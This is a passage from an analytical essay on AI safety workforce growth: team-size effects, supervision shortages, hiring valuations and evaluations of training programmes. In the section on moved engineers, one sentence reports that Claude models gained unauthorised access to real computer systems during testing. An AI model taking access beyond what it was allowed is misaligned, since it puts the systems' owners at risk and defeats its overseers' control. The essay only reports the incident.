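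Newcomers have to learn the project from people who would otherwise be working to finish it. Communication also takes more time as a team grows, because a team of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs who may need to keep each other informed. A team of ten has 45 pairs, nine more than a team of nine, and a team of 50 has 1,225.

Whether the law holds depends on how much work is left. Suppose six people have two months of work remaining, or 12 person-months. Two newcomers join, need two months of training and each take up half of one experienced person's time until they are trained. The team does 10 person-months of work in the first two months, and all eight people then need another week to finish, so the newcomers delay the team by a week. If six months of work had remained, the team would have finished about three weeks sooner with the newcomers than without them. Hiring just before AI safety's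 deadline could therefore reduce what a team achieves, while hiring the same people a few years earlier would increase it.

Brooks thought his law greatly oversimplified things. Few teams of 50 need all 1,225 links between members. If a team splits into five groups of ten and only the group leaders talk across groups, 235 links are enough. This works when the groups' tasks are fairly separate, which is easier to arrange for ten independent evaluations than for one large training run.

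*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gives a simple model of the best team size. The time a team of n people needs is

T = cE/n + kn,

where E is the amount of work, c is the human time each unit takes and k is the coordination time that each member costs every other. T is lowest when n = √(cE/k). With E = 5,000, c = 1 and k = 0.5, the best size is 100 people, who finish in 100 units of time and spend half of it coordinating. Fifty people would need 125 units. Doubling the staff from 50 to 100 thus saves 20% of the time but uses 60% more labour.

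In the same model, capable AI agents reduce the best team size from 100 to 18, because they leave less work to divide among people and also need some coordination. The model isn't based on data, so these figures only illustrate how these effects interact.

### One senior researcher and several juniors

The need for supervision is probably the most important of these drawbacks for AI safety, where employers report a shortage of people who can supervise. Suppose a senior researcher working alone produces 1.0 units of research a year. Each junior produces 0.3 units and takes up 10% of the senior's time, so each adds a net 0.2. With five juniors, the team produces 2.0 units.

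This assumes that the fifth junior gets supervision as good as the first did. If supervision gets worse as the senior takes on more people, each new junior also makes the others less productive. The last column of the table assumes that every junior's output drops by 0.02 whenever another one joins.

| Juniors | Team output if supervision stays as good | Team output if supervision gets worse |
|---|---|---|
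| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 1.48 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| 6 | 2.20 | 1.60 |
| 8 | 2.60 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 1.20 |

In the last column, the sixth junior adds nothing to the team's output. An employer could easily miss this, because each of the six still produces 0.20 and takes only 0.10 of supervision. But adding the sixth also lowers the other five juniors' combined output by 0.10, which cancels the gain. An employer who compared each junior's output with the time spent on them would still see a small net gain at ten juniors, when the team produces a quarter less than it did with five.

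The answer changes if juniors become seniors. Suppose that after three years half of them become seniors who each produce 1.0 a year, and the other half leave research. The sixth junior then adds nothing for the first three years and an average of 0.5 a year afterwards. The total is zero if the deadline is two years away, 1.0 if it is five years away and 3.5 if it is ten years away.

Poor supervision may also reduce the number of trainees who become senior researchers. If adding a sixth trainee lowers each one's chance from 50% to 40%, the group produces an average of 2.4 senior researchers instead of 2.5.

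If each junior has a 50% chance of becoming a senior, the number of seniors can grow by 21% a year with about 1.5 juniors per senior, which is well within what one person can supervise. But if only a quarter of seniors supervise juniors, each of those supervisors needs about six. Getting more seniors to supervise could therefore help as much as recruiting better juniors. These figures are all invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones in AI safety.

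### Opposite answers from open-source software

Open-source projects publicly record who changed which line of code and when, so they are useful for studying coordination costs. Two groups at ETH Zurich used such records and reached opposite conclusions.

Didier Sornette and colleagues reported in 2014 that output rose more than in proportion to team size in 104 of 164 projects. In 2016, Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer studied 58 large projects with more than 30,000 developers. They found that output per person fell as teams grew in 56 projects and had no clear relationship with team size in the other two. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) describes growing coordination as one of the causes the 2016 study pointed to.

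In *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), Maillart and Sornette responded to Scholtes's claim that larger teams are less productive. They thought the results might differ because most of the projects they studied had fewer than 50 contributors, while all of Scholtes's had more.

In *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Gut and Goldman (2024) applied Scholtes's method to Sornette's projects and Sornette's method to Scholtes's projects. Output per person fell in 130 of 159 projects from Sornette's sample under Scholtes's method, and rose in 55 of 58 projects from Scholtes's sample under Sornette's method, so the method evidently mattered more than the sample.

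They found a fault in each analysis. They could reproduce Sornette's results only by discarding periods in which the relationship between team size and output was not statistically significant, which removes many of the weak relationships. Scholtes's method included the first months of each project, when one or two people often upload a large body of code written earlier and so appear extremely productive. Correcting both faults narrowed the gap, but Sornette's method still showed output per person rising with team size in 85% of projects, compared with 37% for Scholtes's.

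The studies' different definitions of a team probably explain some of the remaining difference in their results. Sornette counted the people who contributed in a five-day window, so a team looks larger in a busy week. Scholtes counted everyone who had contributed in the past 295 days, which is closer to a list of staff but includes people who fixed one error and left.

About 90% of suitable projects on GitHub have 15 or fewer developers, so a random sample would include few large teams. To avoid this sampling problem, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, drew 201 projects from ten size bands ranging from two people to 1,711. They also removed very large code changes, which tend to be uploads of old code.

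Output per person fell with team size on all eight of the study's measures. Its estimates imply that doubling a team lowers output per member by 13–21%, so total output rises by 58–74%. One more member adds about 66–80% as much as the average member.

Gote and colleagues emphasise a larger fall, of 22–30% per member. This figure comes from comparing teams in which people edit the code of equally many colleagues and spend equal shares of their effort on other people's code. But developers in larger teams tend to work with more colleagues, and developers who work with more colleagues are more productive. Holding the number of colleagues constant leaves out this way a larger team helps, so the smaller fall is probably a better guide to what happens when a team grows.

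Team size alone accounted for less than 15% of the variation in output per person. Small teams differed from one another by a factor of up to 10,000, so a team's members and project matter far more than its size.

Results from such records can also depend on the software that extracts them. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!... I did it again*, repeated three influential studies of software development with four different tools. Two studies' conclusions held with every tool, but the third's changed depending on the tool. Lines of code are also a doubtful measure of value, even in software. A researcher who spends a month finding out that an approach can't work may write very little code.

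### British biology groups

Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, asked British biologists who led groups how many people worked for them, then counted the papers each leader had published over the previous five years. The 398 groups averaged 7.3 members, including the leader, and 22 papers. A group with 1% more people had about 0.57% more papers.

This could mean that larger groups work less efficiently, but the researchers found a better explanation. A straight line fitted the data as well as a curve did:

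papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × (members other than the leader).

On this line, each extra member adds 1.9 papers, however large the group already is. Papers per person fall only because the leader's larger contribution is averaged over more people. For example, the tenth member adds 1.9 papers to a group that then averages 2.7 per person. Experience also matters, as a postdoctoral researcher added 3.5 papers in five years and a doctoral student added 1.5.

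The obvious criticism is that good leaders attract money and students. Their groups are then large because they publish a lot, and some of the 1.9 papers credited to each member are really due to the leader. Another error probably makes the effect of group size look too small, because the survey measured size imprecisely, recording it on one day but counting papers over five years. Only 398 of the 2,849 academics who received the email were in the final analysis, and unproductive leaders may have been less willing to reply.

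The papers had 9.3 authors on average, and a paper written by two groups would count in full for each. But Cook and colleagues got almost the same result, 0.56 instead of 0.57, when they counted only papers with the group leader as first or last author, which is where the leader of a biology project usually appears.

Other research on teams gives little reason to trust a single figure. The review *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* lists twelve studies of research teams with one overall result each. Three found diminishing returns, three found increasing returns and three found constant returns. Two found that medium-sized teams did best, and one had no clear answer.

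Claims about the best group size deserve particular caution. *Rate of publication hastens, but number of publications slows academic promotion* reports that professors' publications peaked in groups of more than six members, but at most about 10% of the professors at any rank worked in groups that large.

### Citations and new ideas

Science has moved toward larger teams, which suggests that they aren't simply wasteful. The average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Even in mathematics, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57%. By 2000, papers by teams received 2.1 times as many citations as papers by one author and were 6.3 times as likely to reach 1,000 citations.

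But these figures are for citations per paper. The average team paper has at least 3.5 authors, so 2.1 times the citations per paper is at most 0.6 times as many per author. Two-author papers in the 1990s had 1.74 times the citations of solo papers, or 0.87 times as many per author. Dividing citations equally can be unfair to teams, since someone with nine co-authors may have spent only a few weeks on the paper. The data don't include the hours each person worked, so they can't show whether a researcher achieves more alone or in a team. Better-known scientists may also find co-authors more easily, and their papers would attract citations anyway.

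Small teams seem more likely to introduce ideas that displace earlier work, while large teams tend to develop existing ones. Wu, Wang and Evans found this pattern in more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014 (*Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, 2019).

They measured this with a disruption index. AcaWiki's summary of the paper gives the formula as

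D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k).

For a given paper, n_i is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, n_j is the number that cite both, and n_k is the number that cite only the references. If these counts are 60, 20 and 20, D is 0.4. A score near 1 means that almost all of these later papers cite the paper without its references, and a score near −1 means that almost all of them cite both.

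This index is open to dispute because it depends on reference lists. If a database has lost a paper's reference list, n_j and n_k are both zero and the paper scores the maximum of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. A longer reference list gives later authors more chances to cite something on it, which usually lowers the score. Large teams could therefore look less disruptive partly because they cite more papers. Author counts are also a rough measure of how many people did the thinking, since not every author helps to conceive the ideas (*Do more heads imply better performance?*, 2026).

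Work can also be useful without being disruptive. A large team that gets an existing interpretability method to work on a much bigger model might score low on disruption, even if this is exactly what AI companies need.

The sociologist John Walsh told The Conversation that the effect appears even between one and ten people. He thought small teams take more chances because a failure costs less money and damages fewer careers. In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, the researchers advise funders to act like venture capitalists and support many small, largely unrelated efforts. That advice suits a field whose researchers don't know which approach will work, but it fits less well when they have a good method and need people to apply it.

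### Crowded fields

A field can also become too large for its members to follow. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. For each subject and year, they measured how unequally papers shared the citations and how much the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers changed from one year to the next.

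In subjects that published more papers each year, the most-cited papers tended to stay the most cited. Chu and Evans argue that readers with too much to read rely on well-known work, so it is hard to get a new idea published, read or cited unless it refers to that work. If so, one more researcher in a large field also makes it slightly harder for everyone else to be noticed.

The main alternative explanation is that fields grow at the same time as they settle on an approach. A young field may try many approaches until it finds a good one, which then attracts more people. Chu and Evans accept in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that they can't rule this out. In that case, the leading papers would keep their lead because they were good, and fewer researchers would not have helped.

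The main machine-learning conferences have accepted about a thousand safety papers so far in 2026, few enough that a diligent reader could still skim all the titles. But a safety result meant to influence how companies train models has to compete for attention with all the other papers at those conferences.

### Recent evidence from teams that use AI

Nobody seems to have published a study of machine-learning researchers like the one on British biology groups. The closest recent work deals with small experiments or AI agents.

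*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which research teams used AI tools under deadline pressure. The teams generated material faster than they could evaluate it together, and because members used the tools in private, they found it harder to maintain a shared understanding of the project. The pilot didn't measure whether the research got better or worse. But if AI lets people produce drafts and code with little effort, checking a newcomer's work becomes a larger share of the time and effort she requires from colleagues.

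Another experiment, *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026), compared human teams of three and six. The teams of six scored slightly lower for creativity (0.142 against 0.155), but chance could easily explain the difference. Their ideas were somewhat more useful and perhaps less novel, which fits the pattern in the disruption data, though the evidence for both differences is weak.

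Scientists who write with AI may also work in smaller teams. *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026) compared matched articles from PLoS journals. Those with clear signs of AI-assisted writing had 5.81 authors on average, and those without had 6.07. AI may be replacing some co-authors, or people with fewer co-authors may just need more help with writing.

Teams of AI agents show no single best size either. *AutoScientists* (2026) tested groups of 2, 4, 9 and 14 agents on three tasks, and the best size varied with the task. It lists duplicate proposals, repeated dead ends, and more communication without better results as signs that a team is too large. These signs would apply equally well to people. In *rTaste* (2026), teams of agents proposed 0.71 more good experiments out of five than single agents did, but the 95% interval (−0.10 to 1.52) included zero.

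### The tenth member or a new pair

Suppose two people can either join a group of eight or start their own, with one of them leading. Under the linear fit to the British biology data, they would add 3.8 papers over five years by joining and produce 12.0, or 3.2 times as many, by starting their own group. Under the open-source estimates, they would produce 1.7 to 2.5 times as much as a new group as they would add to the larger one.

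These ratios overstate how productive new pairs are, because the data leave out most failed pairs. The biology study included only leaders who had been at the same university for five years, and the software study included only projects that were still active. If a failed pair produces nothing, starting one is better only if its chance of success exceeds roughly 30% by the biology estimate, or 60% by the least favourable open-source estimate. The pair also needs someone capable of leading it. Cook and colleagues favour funding more group leaders, but they warn that this would probably lower leaders' average quality.

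The tenth member's contribution depends heavily on what the other nine lack. In the earlier team of one senior and eight juniors, where supervision gets worse as numbers grow, adding another junior lowers output from 1.48 to 1.36. Output rises to 3.12 if the tenth member is instead a senior who takes over four of the juniors. That gain of 1.64 is more than the 1.2 that the same senior and a new junior would produce in a team of their own.

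The engineer should therefore ask who would supervise her and how many people they already supervise. If she is experienced enough to supervise others, joining an overstretched team may well be better than founding a new one. Otherwise, a small team with a capable leader and time to teach her will probably gain more from her than a large team whose leader is too busy.

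## What AI safety employers and hiring figures show

AI safety employers say they are short of people who can supervise junior researchers. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS, which trains new researchers by pairing them with experienced ones, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Organisations had plenty of talented junior applicants but too few senior researchers to train them. Money didn't solve this, because each senior researcher could take on only a few juniors before supervision got worse.

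Employers therefore try to hire people who need almost no supervision. They rely mostly on having worked with a candidate themselves, or on a recommendation from a researcher they trust. Academic references count for little, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". Even a three-month fellowship can be too short to show whether someone works well alone or only under close supervision. Some larger organisations did have the capacity to take on more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them.

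MATS summarised impressions and didn't report how many interviewees held each view. It also has an interest in the subject, since it trains people for these jobs and asked for donations at the end of its report. But its finding that supervisors are in short supply is more believable because it is slightly awkward for a programme that mostly produces juniors.

### How demand has changed since 2024

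MATS sorts researchers into three types. "Iterators" run experiments quickly within an existing line of research, "Connectors" turn theoretical ideas into new lines of research, and "Amplifiers" manage people and projects. The types come from an earlier MATS report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), for which yams (a pseudonym), Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people.

| Type | Demand in early 2024 | Demand in late 2025 |
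|---|---|---|
| Iterators | Strong almost everywhere | Still strong, but employers expected AI to take over much of the work |
| Connectors | Weak, except for people with an excellent record | Most technical organisations expected them to become more valuable within two years |
| Amplifiers | Strongest at organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Growing, especially in policy |

The interviewees made conflicting predictions in 2024, so there was no clear forecast to check against later events. When a reader asked how well the first report had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally assessed this, but that the three types still seemed useful even though the emphasis was shifting.

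The shortage of managers persisted. In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team called managers its most important vacancy and expected a lack of them to limit its growth. The 2024 report found that a shortage of leaders mainly affected mid-sized organisations, but by late 2025 it was a major problem for technical organisations in general.

MATS's newer forecasts also differ somewhat. Its interviewees expected Connectors to become more valuable, but Ryan Kidd, the programme's co-executive director, predicted in a January 2026 podcast interview that Amplifiers would probably be the most sought-after type within a year or two (The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*). It is too early to judge either prediction.

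Existing employers may also be the wrong people to ask how many Connectors the field needs. One reader of the 2024 report compared it to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Most small organisations form around one founder's idea and have little use for a second founder.

Many of the 2024 interviewees wanted something like 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. A reader objected that if 100 people already work on interpretability, they have probably solved most of the easy problems. One of the report's contributors replied that organisations had huge backlogs of experiments, and that each line of research could probably absorb more than 100 extra Iterators if there were enough managers and money. A backlog means a newcomer would have something to do, but the next experiment may be less valuable than the last.

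The same contributor estimated that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators and accounts for about half of their output, which makes the manager worth 2.5 to 5 employees. This estimate divides credit for the output, whereas the manager's counterfactual contribution depends on what everyone would have done otherwise. Suppose eight people each produce 1.0 under a new manager and would otherwise have produced 0.3. The manager then adds 8 × 0.7 = 5.6, minus whatever the manager would have contributed elsewhere. If the organisation could have promoted one of its own staff instead, the manager adds much less.

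### What employers say a hire is worth

In surveys, some employers have estimated how much their staff are worth in money. The surveys cover organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and careers. Only some of these organisations work on AI safety.

In an early survey, 80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations missing* (2017), 12 organisations gave a median value of $307,000 for the last person they had hired. Later surveys asked how much money an organisation would need to receive to make up for a typical recent hire being unable to work, for it or anyone else, for three years. In 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), the median answer was $450,000 for a junior hire and $3 million for a senior one, up from $250,000 and $1 million a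 year earlier.

These amounts are far above the salaries, yet the organisations were hiring slowly and rejecting people who looked qualified. 80,000 Hours tried to explain this in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire*. The survey asked about people whom the employer had already found, trained and come to trust. A new applicant might not work out, and finding out takes senior staff's time.

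Suppose a successful junior hire is worth $450,000, half of new hires succeed, the others contribute nothing, and recruiting and training each one takes $100,000 worth of senior time. A new hire is then worth a net $125,000 on average. All of these assumed figures except the first are invented, but they show how an organisation could value its last hire highly and still be reluctant to make another.

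The answers also depend on how much an organisation values money. One that can't think of a good use for another million dollars might turn it down to keep a fairly ordinary employee. And respondents had to imagine the employee doing no work anywhere, whereas someone who declines a job usually does something else. 80,000 Hours advised readers not to rely much on the answers. It had a stake in them, because it encourages people to take such jobs and three of the 37 people surveyed were from 80,000 Hours.

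The 2018 survey asked how much a large funder should pay to add one person who could get a technical AI safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million, and the middle 80% ran from $350,000 to $8.2 million. However, the question was about someone who would otherwise not be in the community at all, and respondents may have made different assumptions about what else the funder would buy with the money.

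A later survey asked directly about the runner-up. For Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, leaders estimated how much money would make up for hiring their second choice instead of their first, and how much would make up for leaving the post empty. The forum had 25 respondents, and these are their average answers:

| What happens | Junior post | Senior post |
|---|---|---|
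| The second choice gets the post | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Nobody gets the post | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |

On these averages, the runner-up is worth about two-thirds as much as the first choice. The earlier calculation for the engineer with the job offer assumed that the runner-up was worth 0.9 and put her contribution at 0.58. If he is worth 0.67, her contribution rises to 0.74.

This is only a rough guide, because individual answers typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000 and some respondents found the questions hard to understand. If respondents subtracted the salary that an empty post would save, the runner-up's work is worth more than two-thirds as much as the first choice's. For a junior post with a salary of $100,000, it would be worth about 76% as much.

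### Applications, places and posts

According to Kidd, MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 figure counts everyone who filled in the first form. Among people who completed every stage, MATS accepted about 7%, and Kidd suggested on the podcast that applicants focus on this number.

Kidd has also compared growth in applications to MATS with growth in the field, but his figures for applications vary. In late 2025, he wrote that applications from would-be fellows were growing 1.8-fold a year and those from would-be mentors 2.2-fold. In January 2026, he told The Cognitive Revolution that the rates were 1.4 to 1.7 for fellows and perhaps 1.5 for mentors. Both times, he put growth in the number of working researchers at 1.25-fold a year. On the podcast, he said that rate came from the public headcount of the field, so it has all the weaknesses of that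 headcount.

How fast competition for posts grows depends on which figure for application growth is used. If applications grow 1.8-fold a year and new posts 1.25-fold, applications per post triple in three years. If applications grow only 1.4-fold a year, applications per post rise by 40% over the same period.

Neither rate fits the fall in MATS's acceptance rate very well. If the rate fell from 33% to 4.3% in three years, applications per place nearly doubled every year. Even a fall from 33% to 7% means they grew 68% a year, and total applications grew faster still because MATS was also adding places. The growth rates Kidd gave probably describe only the more recent programmes.

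Applications can also rise faster than the number of able people. The same person may apply to several programmes, and MATS has started advertising, including on the podcast that interviewed Kidd. (The host, who also donates to MATS, said the interview wasn't part of the sponsorship.) Other programmes may not have become much harder to enter. A commenter on *Should I apply to a 3–5% acceptance rate fellowship?* guessed that acceptance rates across AI safety programmes had stayed roughly constant for two years because places had increased too. One programme, Pivotal, went from 15 places to 38.

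### Why hundreds of applicants may not mean an easy replacement

One AI safety organisation received 670 applications for a special-projects post, according to *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026). A hiring manager at another organisation said at least 20 candidates in each round looked qualified straight away. Yet some posts stay empty for months, and candidates said some employers would rather leave a post unfilled than risk hiring the wrong person.

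These accounts come from 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to enter the field. Most had responded to an earlier article about the difficulty of getting in, so they may have had worse experiences than usual. Many were also seeking operations, communications or policy jobs, so their experiences may not reflect the job market for engineers seeking research posts.

Some of the 670 applications probably came from people who applied for dozens of posts. Others came from people who couldn't do the job. Recruiters described CVs so closely tailored to the advertisement that applicants couldn't discuss the experience they had listed. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in trial work.

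If the engineer's runner-up would certainly have been appointed in her place, and would otherwise do work worth 30% of hers, she adds at least half of what she produces only if his work in the post would be worth no more than 80% of hers. That limit falls to 50% if he would otherwise do nothing useful. If his other work is worth 30% of hers but there is a 30% chance that the post would have stayed empty, she adds about half of what she produces even if he is just as good as she is.

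The productivity gap between the best two applicants depends more on how unequal the applicants are than on how many apply. If productivity follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the second-best of 10 applicants is typically about 92% as productive as the best, and the second-best of 670 about 96%. If productivity instead follows a power law with an exponent of 3, so that a few people are far better than the rest, the second-best is typically 79% as productive as the best, whether there are 10 applicants or 670. Both calculations assume that the employer can recognise the best applicant, which may be difficult even after a three-month fellowship.

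A junior research post with many good applicants is therefore probably easy to fill, and whoever takes it adds much less to the field than she produces. Someone who can supervise may add more, because without her the post might stay empty and several juniors might go unhired. Kidd said that hiring managers told MATS they had money and a clear need, but that "people are not at our bar". If so, a shortage of suitable people limits their hiring more than a fixed number of places does.

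### Are the newcomers getting better?

In late 2025, Kidd argued that AI safety undervalues people who found organisations and training programmes. He wanted the field to grow 10- to 100-fold in eight years, which would require 33% to 78% growth a year. At 25% a year, it would grow only sixfold. He acknowledged a conflict of interest, since he runs such an organisation.

Much of the argument that followed was about the quality of recent entrants. Kidd said that MATS had raised its standard with every programme, and that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding-test scores had all improved. One critic replied that the typical participant had obviously got worse, and that half of current participants could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd disagreed, but accepted that participants now spend more time on experiments and less on strategy.

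Someone who took part in both an earlier and a later cohort said that the earlier one had more outstanding people and more very weak ones, and that average quality had perhaps fallen slightly since. They said most people in the later cohort were still very concerned about existential risk. Another commenter suggested that the first cohorts drew on a backlog of people who had been interested in AI safety for years, and that this backlog had since run out.

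Both sides may be partly right because they value different things. If 20 of 30 participants in an early cohort had thought hard about existential risk, and 40 of 100 in a current cohort have, the share has fallen from 67% to 40% while the number has doubled. Kidd similarly said that the share of Connectors had probably fallen but their number had risen.

The acceptance rate may be falling because more able people are applying, or because more people are applying mainly to get a well-paid job in machine learning. Mentors' ratings are better evidence, but new mentors may care more about coding or mark more generously. Comparing ratings by the same mentors over several years would help, but MATS doesn't seem to have published such a comparison.

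### New organisations or large companies

Kidd's critics also doubted that new organisations were the best way to employ more people. One pointed out that anyone who simply wants the field to grow can join a large employer such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can hire a great many people, although he thought this would often do harm. Kidd didn't believe that a great founder would do more for the field's growth there than by starting a research organisation or training programme.

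Several commenters who agreed that the field needs more founders thought few newcomers should try to become one. A founder has to decide which research is worth doing, with no mentor to consult and little feedback when the decision is wrong. Another commenter argued that founders should work on problems nobody else is tackling instead of starting a fifth evaluations company.

Recruiting can also backfire. One person who helped run recruitment workshops between 2018 and 2020 said the participant he had most clearly influenced soon left his job to work on making OpenAI's models more capable. The organizer still guessed the workshops had done more good than harm.

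Large employers are growing fast. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and that he believed one person on it had 18 direct reports. If nobody leaves, a team that triples in a year has two members who joined that year for every one who was there before, compared with one for every four in a team that grows by 25%.

Some critics worry that newcomers will arrive faster than the field can teach them. When a field grows slowly, newcomers have time to learn what earlier researchers worked out, and can then teach the next arrivals. Kidd answered that funders and training programmes can keep their standards high, and that a larger field could achieve more in total even if the average researcher were less able. His critics expected rejected applicants to press programmes to lower those standards, as the critics believe has happened at elite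 universities.

Kidd's answer leaves out the time newcomers take from the few people who can supervise them. The faster growth at large companies is less worrying if many of their recruits were already experienced.

### Engineers moved from other work

MATS found that large AI companies mostly fill jobs applying safety research to their products by moving their own engineers, who already know the company's code and systems. The work requires making a model safer without making it worse at other tasks, which people outside the companies have little chance to learn.

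A much larger move became public in August 2026. Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) after several incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing. Anthropic said it had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work during an earlier company-wide push, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* instead describes the move as current and mainly about security.

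Those 150 people outnumber the 119 safety staff Glass.ai found at Anthropic and equal about a quarter of the 604 technical staff in the 2025 headcount. But few of them are likely to have become safety researchers. Securing a company's servers requires different skills from working out whether a model has dangerous goals, and a temporary move adds little to the pool of researchers. If the move lasted three months, it provided about 38 person-years of work. The company that reported the figure also had good reason to show it was taking security seriously.

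Transfers like this make some jobs much easier to fill without hiring an outside engineer. If she takes a job hardening Anthropic's infrastructure, she may displace one of its product engineers, and her main effect may be to let him go back to building products. The company would find it much harder to transfer someone who can choose a research direction and supervise five juniors.

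## What evaluations of training programmes and grants show

People who run AI safety training programmes usually report how many of their graduates now work in the field. Some of those graduates would have entered it without the programme. To work out how many researchers the programme added, an evaluator has to estimate what the participants would otherwise have done.

### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into teams with a mentor for a research project lasting a few weeks. Its organisers paid Arb Research, a consultancy, $10,000 to assess it, and Holton and Yagudin published the results in January 2024.

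One evaluation covered the later careers of 101 people from three online camps. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI before the camp but had published something since, not counting work that grew out of their camp project. Some of the 21 already had research experience in AI or a related field, so they may have been heading for safety research anyway. Excluding them leaves 8 people who plausibly changed course because of the camp.

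Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants from every camp and got 24 replies. Four people called the camp pivotal to starting alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. People with strong opinions are more likely to answer such surveys, so the most cautious estimate assumes that the camp converted nobody who didn't reply, which gives 4 out of 249.

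The organisers proposed spending $60,000 to $300,000 a year on about 100 participants, or $600 to $3,000 each. Dividing the cost per participant by each conversion rate gives the cost of one added researcher.

| Who counts as an added researcher | Number | Rate | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who first published after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% | $2,900–$14,400 |
| Those who plausibly changed course | 8 of 101 | 7.9% | $7,600–$37,900 |
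| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% | $3,600–$18,000 |
| The same four, if it converted no one else | 4 of 249 | 1.6% | $37,000–$187,000 |

Holton thought 7.9% was the most reasonable figure and was 70% confident that the true rate was between 5% and 10%. This implies a cost of between $6,000 (with the low budget and the high rate) and $60,000 (with the high budget and the low rate). For comparison, one charitable fund was paying about $80,000 a year to support a safety researcher.

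The rate is based on 8 people out of 101, so chance alone gives it a wide 95% interval, from about 4% to 15%. The judgement about who changed course could also be wrong in either direction, since some people with research experience may have needed the camp to move into safety, and some without it may have been determined to enter the field anyway. The cost figure also leaves out the time that mentors and participants gave.

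Arb disclosed a conflict of interest. Its two directors had attended the camp, and they and the organisers could comment on the report before publication. Holton investigated independently, but the report names one of the directors, Gavin Leech, as a typical researcher the camp produced. In the report's favour, it includes the 1.6% figure although the organisers paid for it, and Holton had expected to find almost no real changes of career.

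Several programmes can also claim credit for the same researcher. One person who commented on the assessment started at the camp, took part in MATS twice and then lived on a research grant.

### Research years per dollar

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety tried to compare very different programmes using a single unit, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning who is at peak productivity. The work has to be on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI models resist inputs designed to fool them. The Center discounts later research by 20% a year.

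An hour of a professor's research counts as ten hours of a scientist's, and an hour from an engineer or doctoral student counts as a tenth of a scientist's hour. Research on trojans (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) counts ten times as much as research on adversarial robustness, and work with little bearing on safety counts for nothing.

For each participant, the modellers multiplied hours of research by weights for role, ability, relevance, productivity, date and the chance of still working in AI. They added up the result over 60 years, with and without the programme, and took the difference as the benefit.

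Their simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and those who do would work for 58 years. If the programme moves them from irrelevant research to adversarial robustness, it adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student, ignoring the discount. The total is 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars.

The full models gave these results:

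| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Baseline: one doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Baseline: one research scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
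| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Safety workshop at a conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Safety social at a conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The Atlas figure is low partly because Atlas's participants were so young. It was 340 before the modellers allowed for the discount, changes in productivity and people leaving AI, and 4.7 afterwards. The modellers didn't discuss their assumptions with Atlas's main organisers, who were too busy, and they left out the benefits of the programme's broader aims.

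The social's figure depends on a guess about how it affected attendees' research. In the model, about 310 people attend, and the relevance of their research rises by an average of 0.05 on a scale where adversarial robustness scores 1. Because many attendees are professors, the average attendee counts as about 2.2 scientists. After discounting and allowing for people who leave AI, the rest of a career is worth about 4.3 years of work today. The average attendee therefore adds 0.05 × 2.2 × 4.3 ≈ 0.5 QARYs, and all 310 add about 150.

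A shift of 0.05 would result if one or two typical attendees out of the 310 moved permanently from irrelevant work to trojans research. That could easily have happened, but nobody checked, and if the social changed nobody's research, it added nothing. The modellers asked practitioners what they believed attendees worked on before and after the social, and acknowledged that this method was not robust. They counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes as an attendee. Even if the estimate is right, a funder can't spend a million dollars on such socials and expect 29,000 QARYs, because there aren't enough suitable conferences and attendees.

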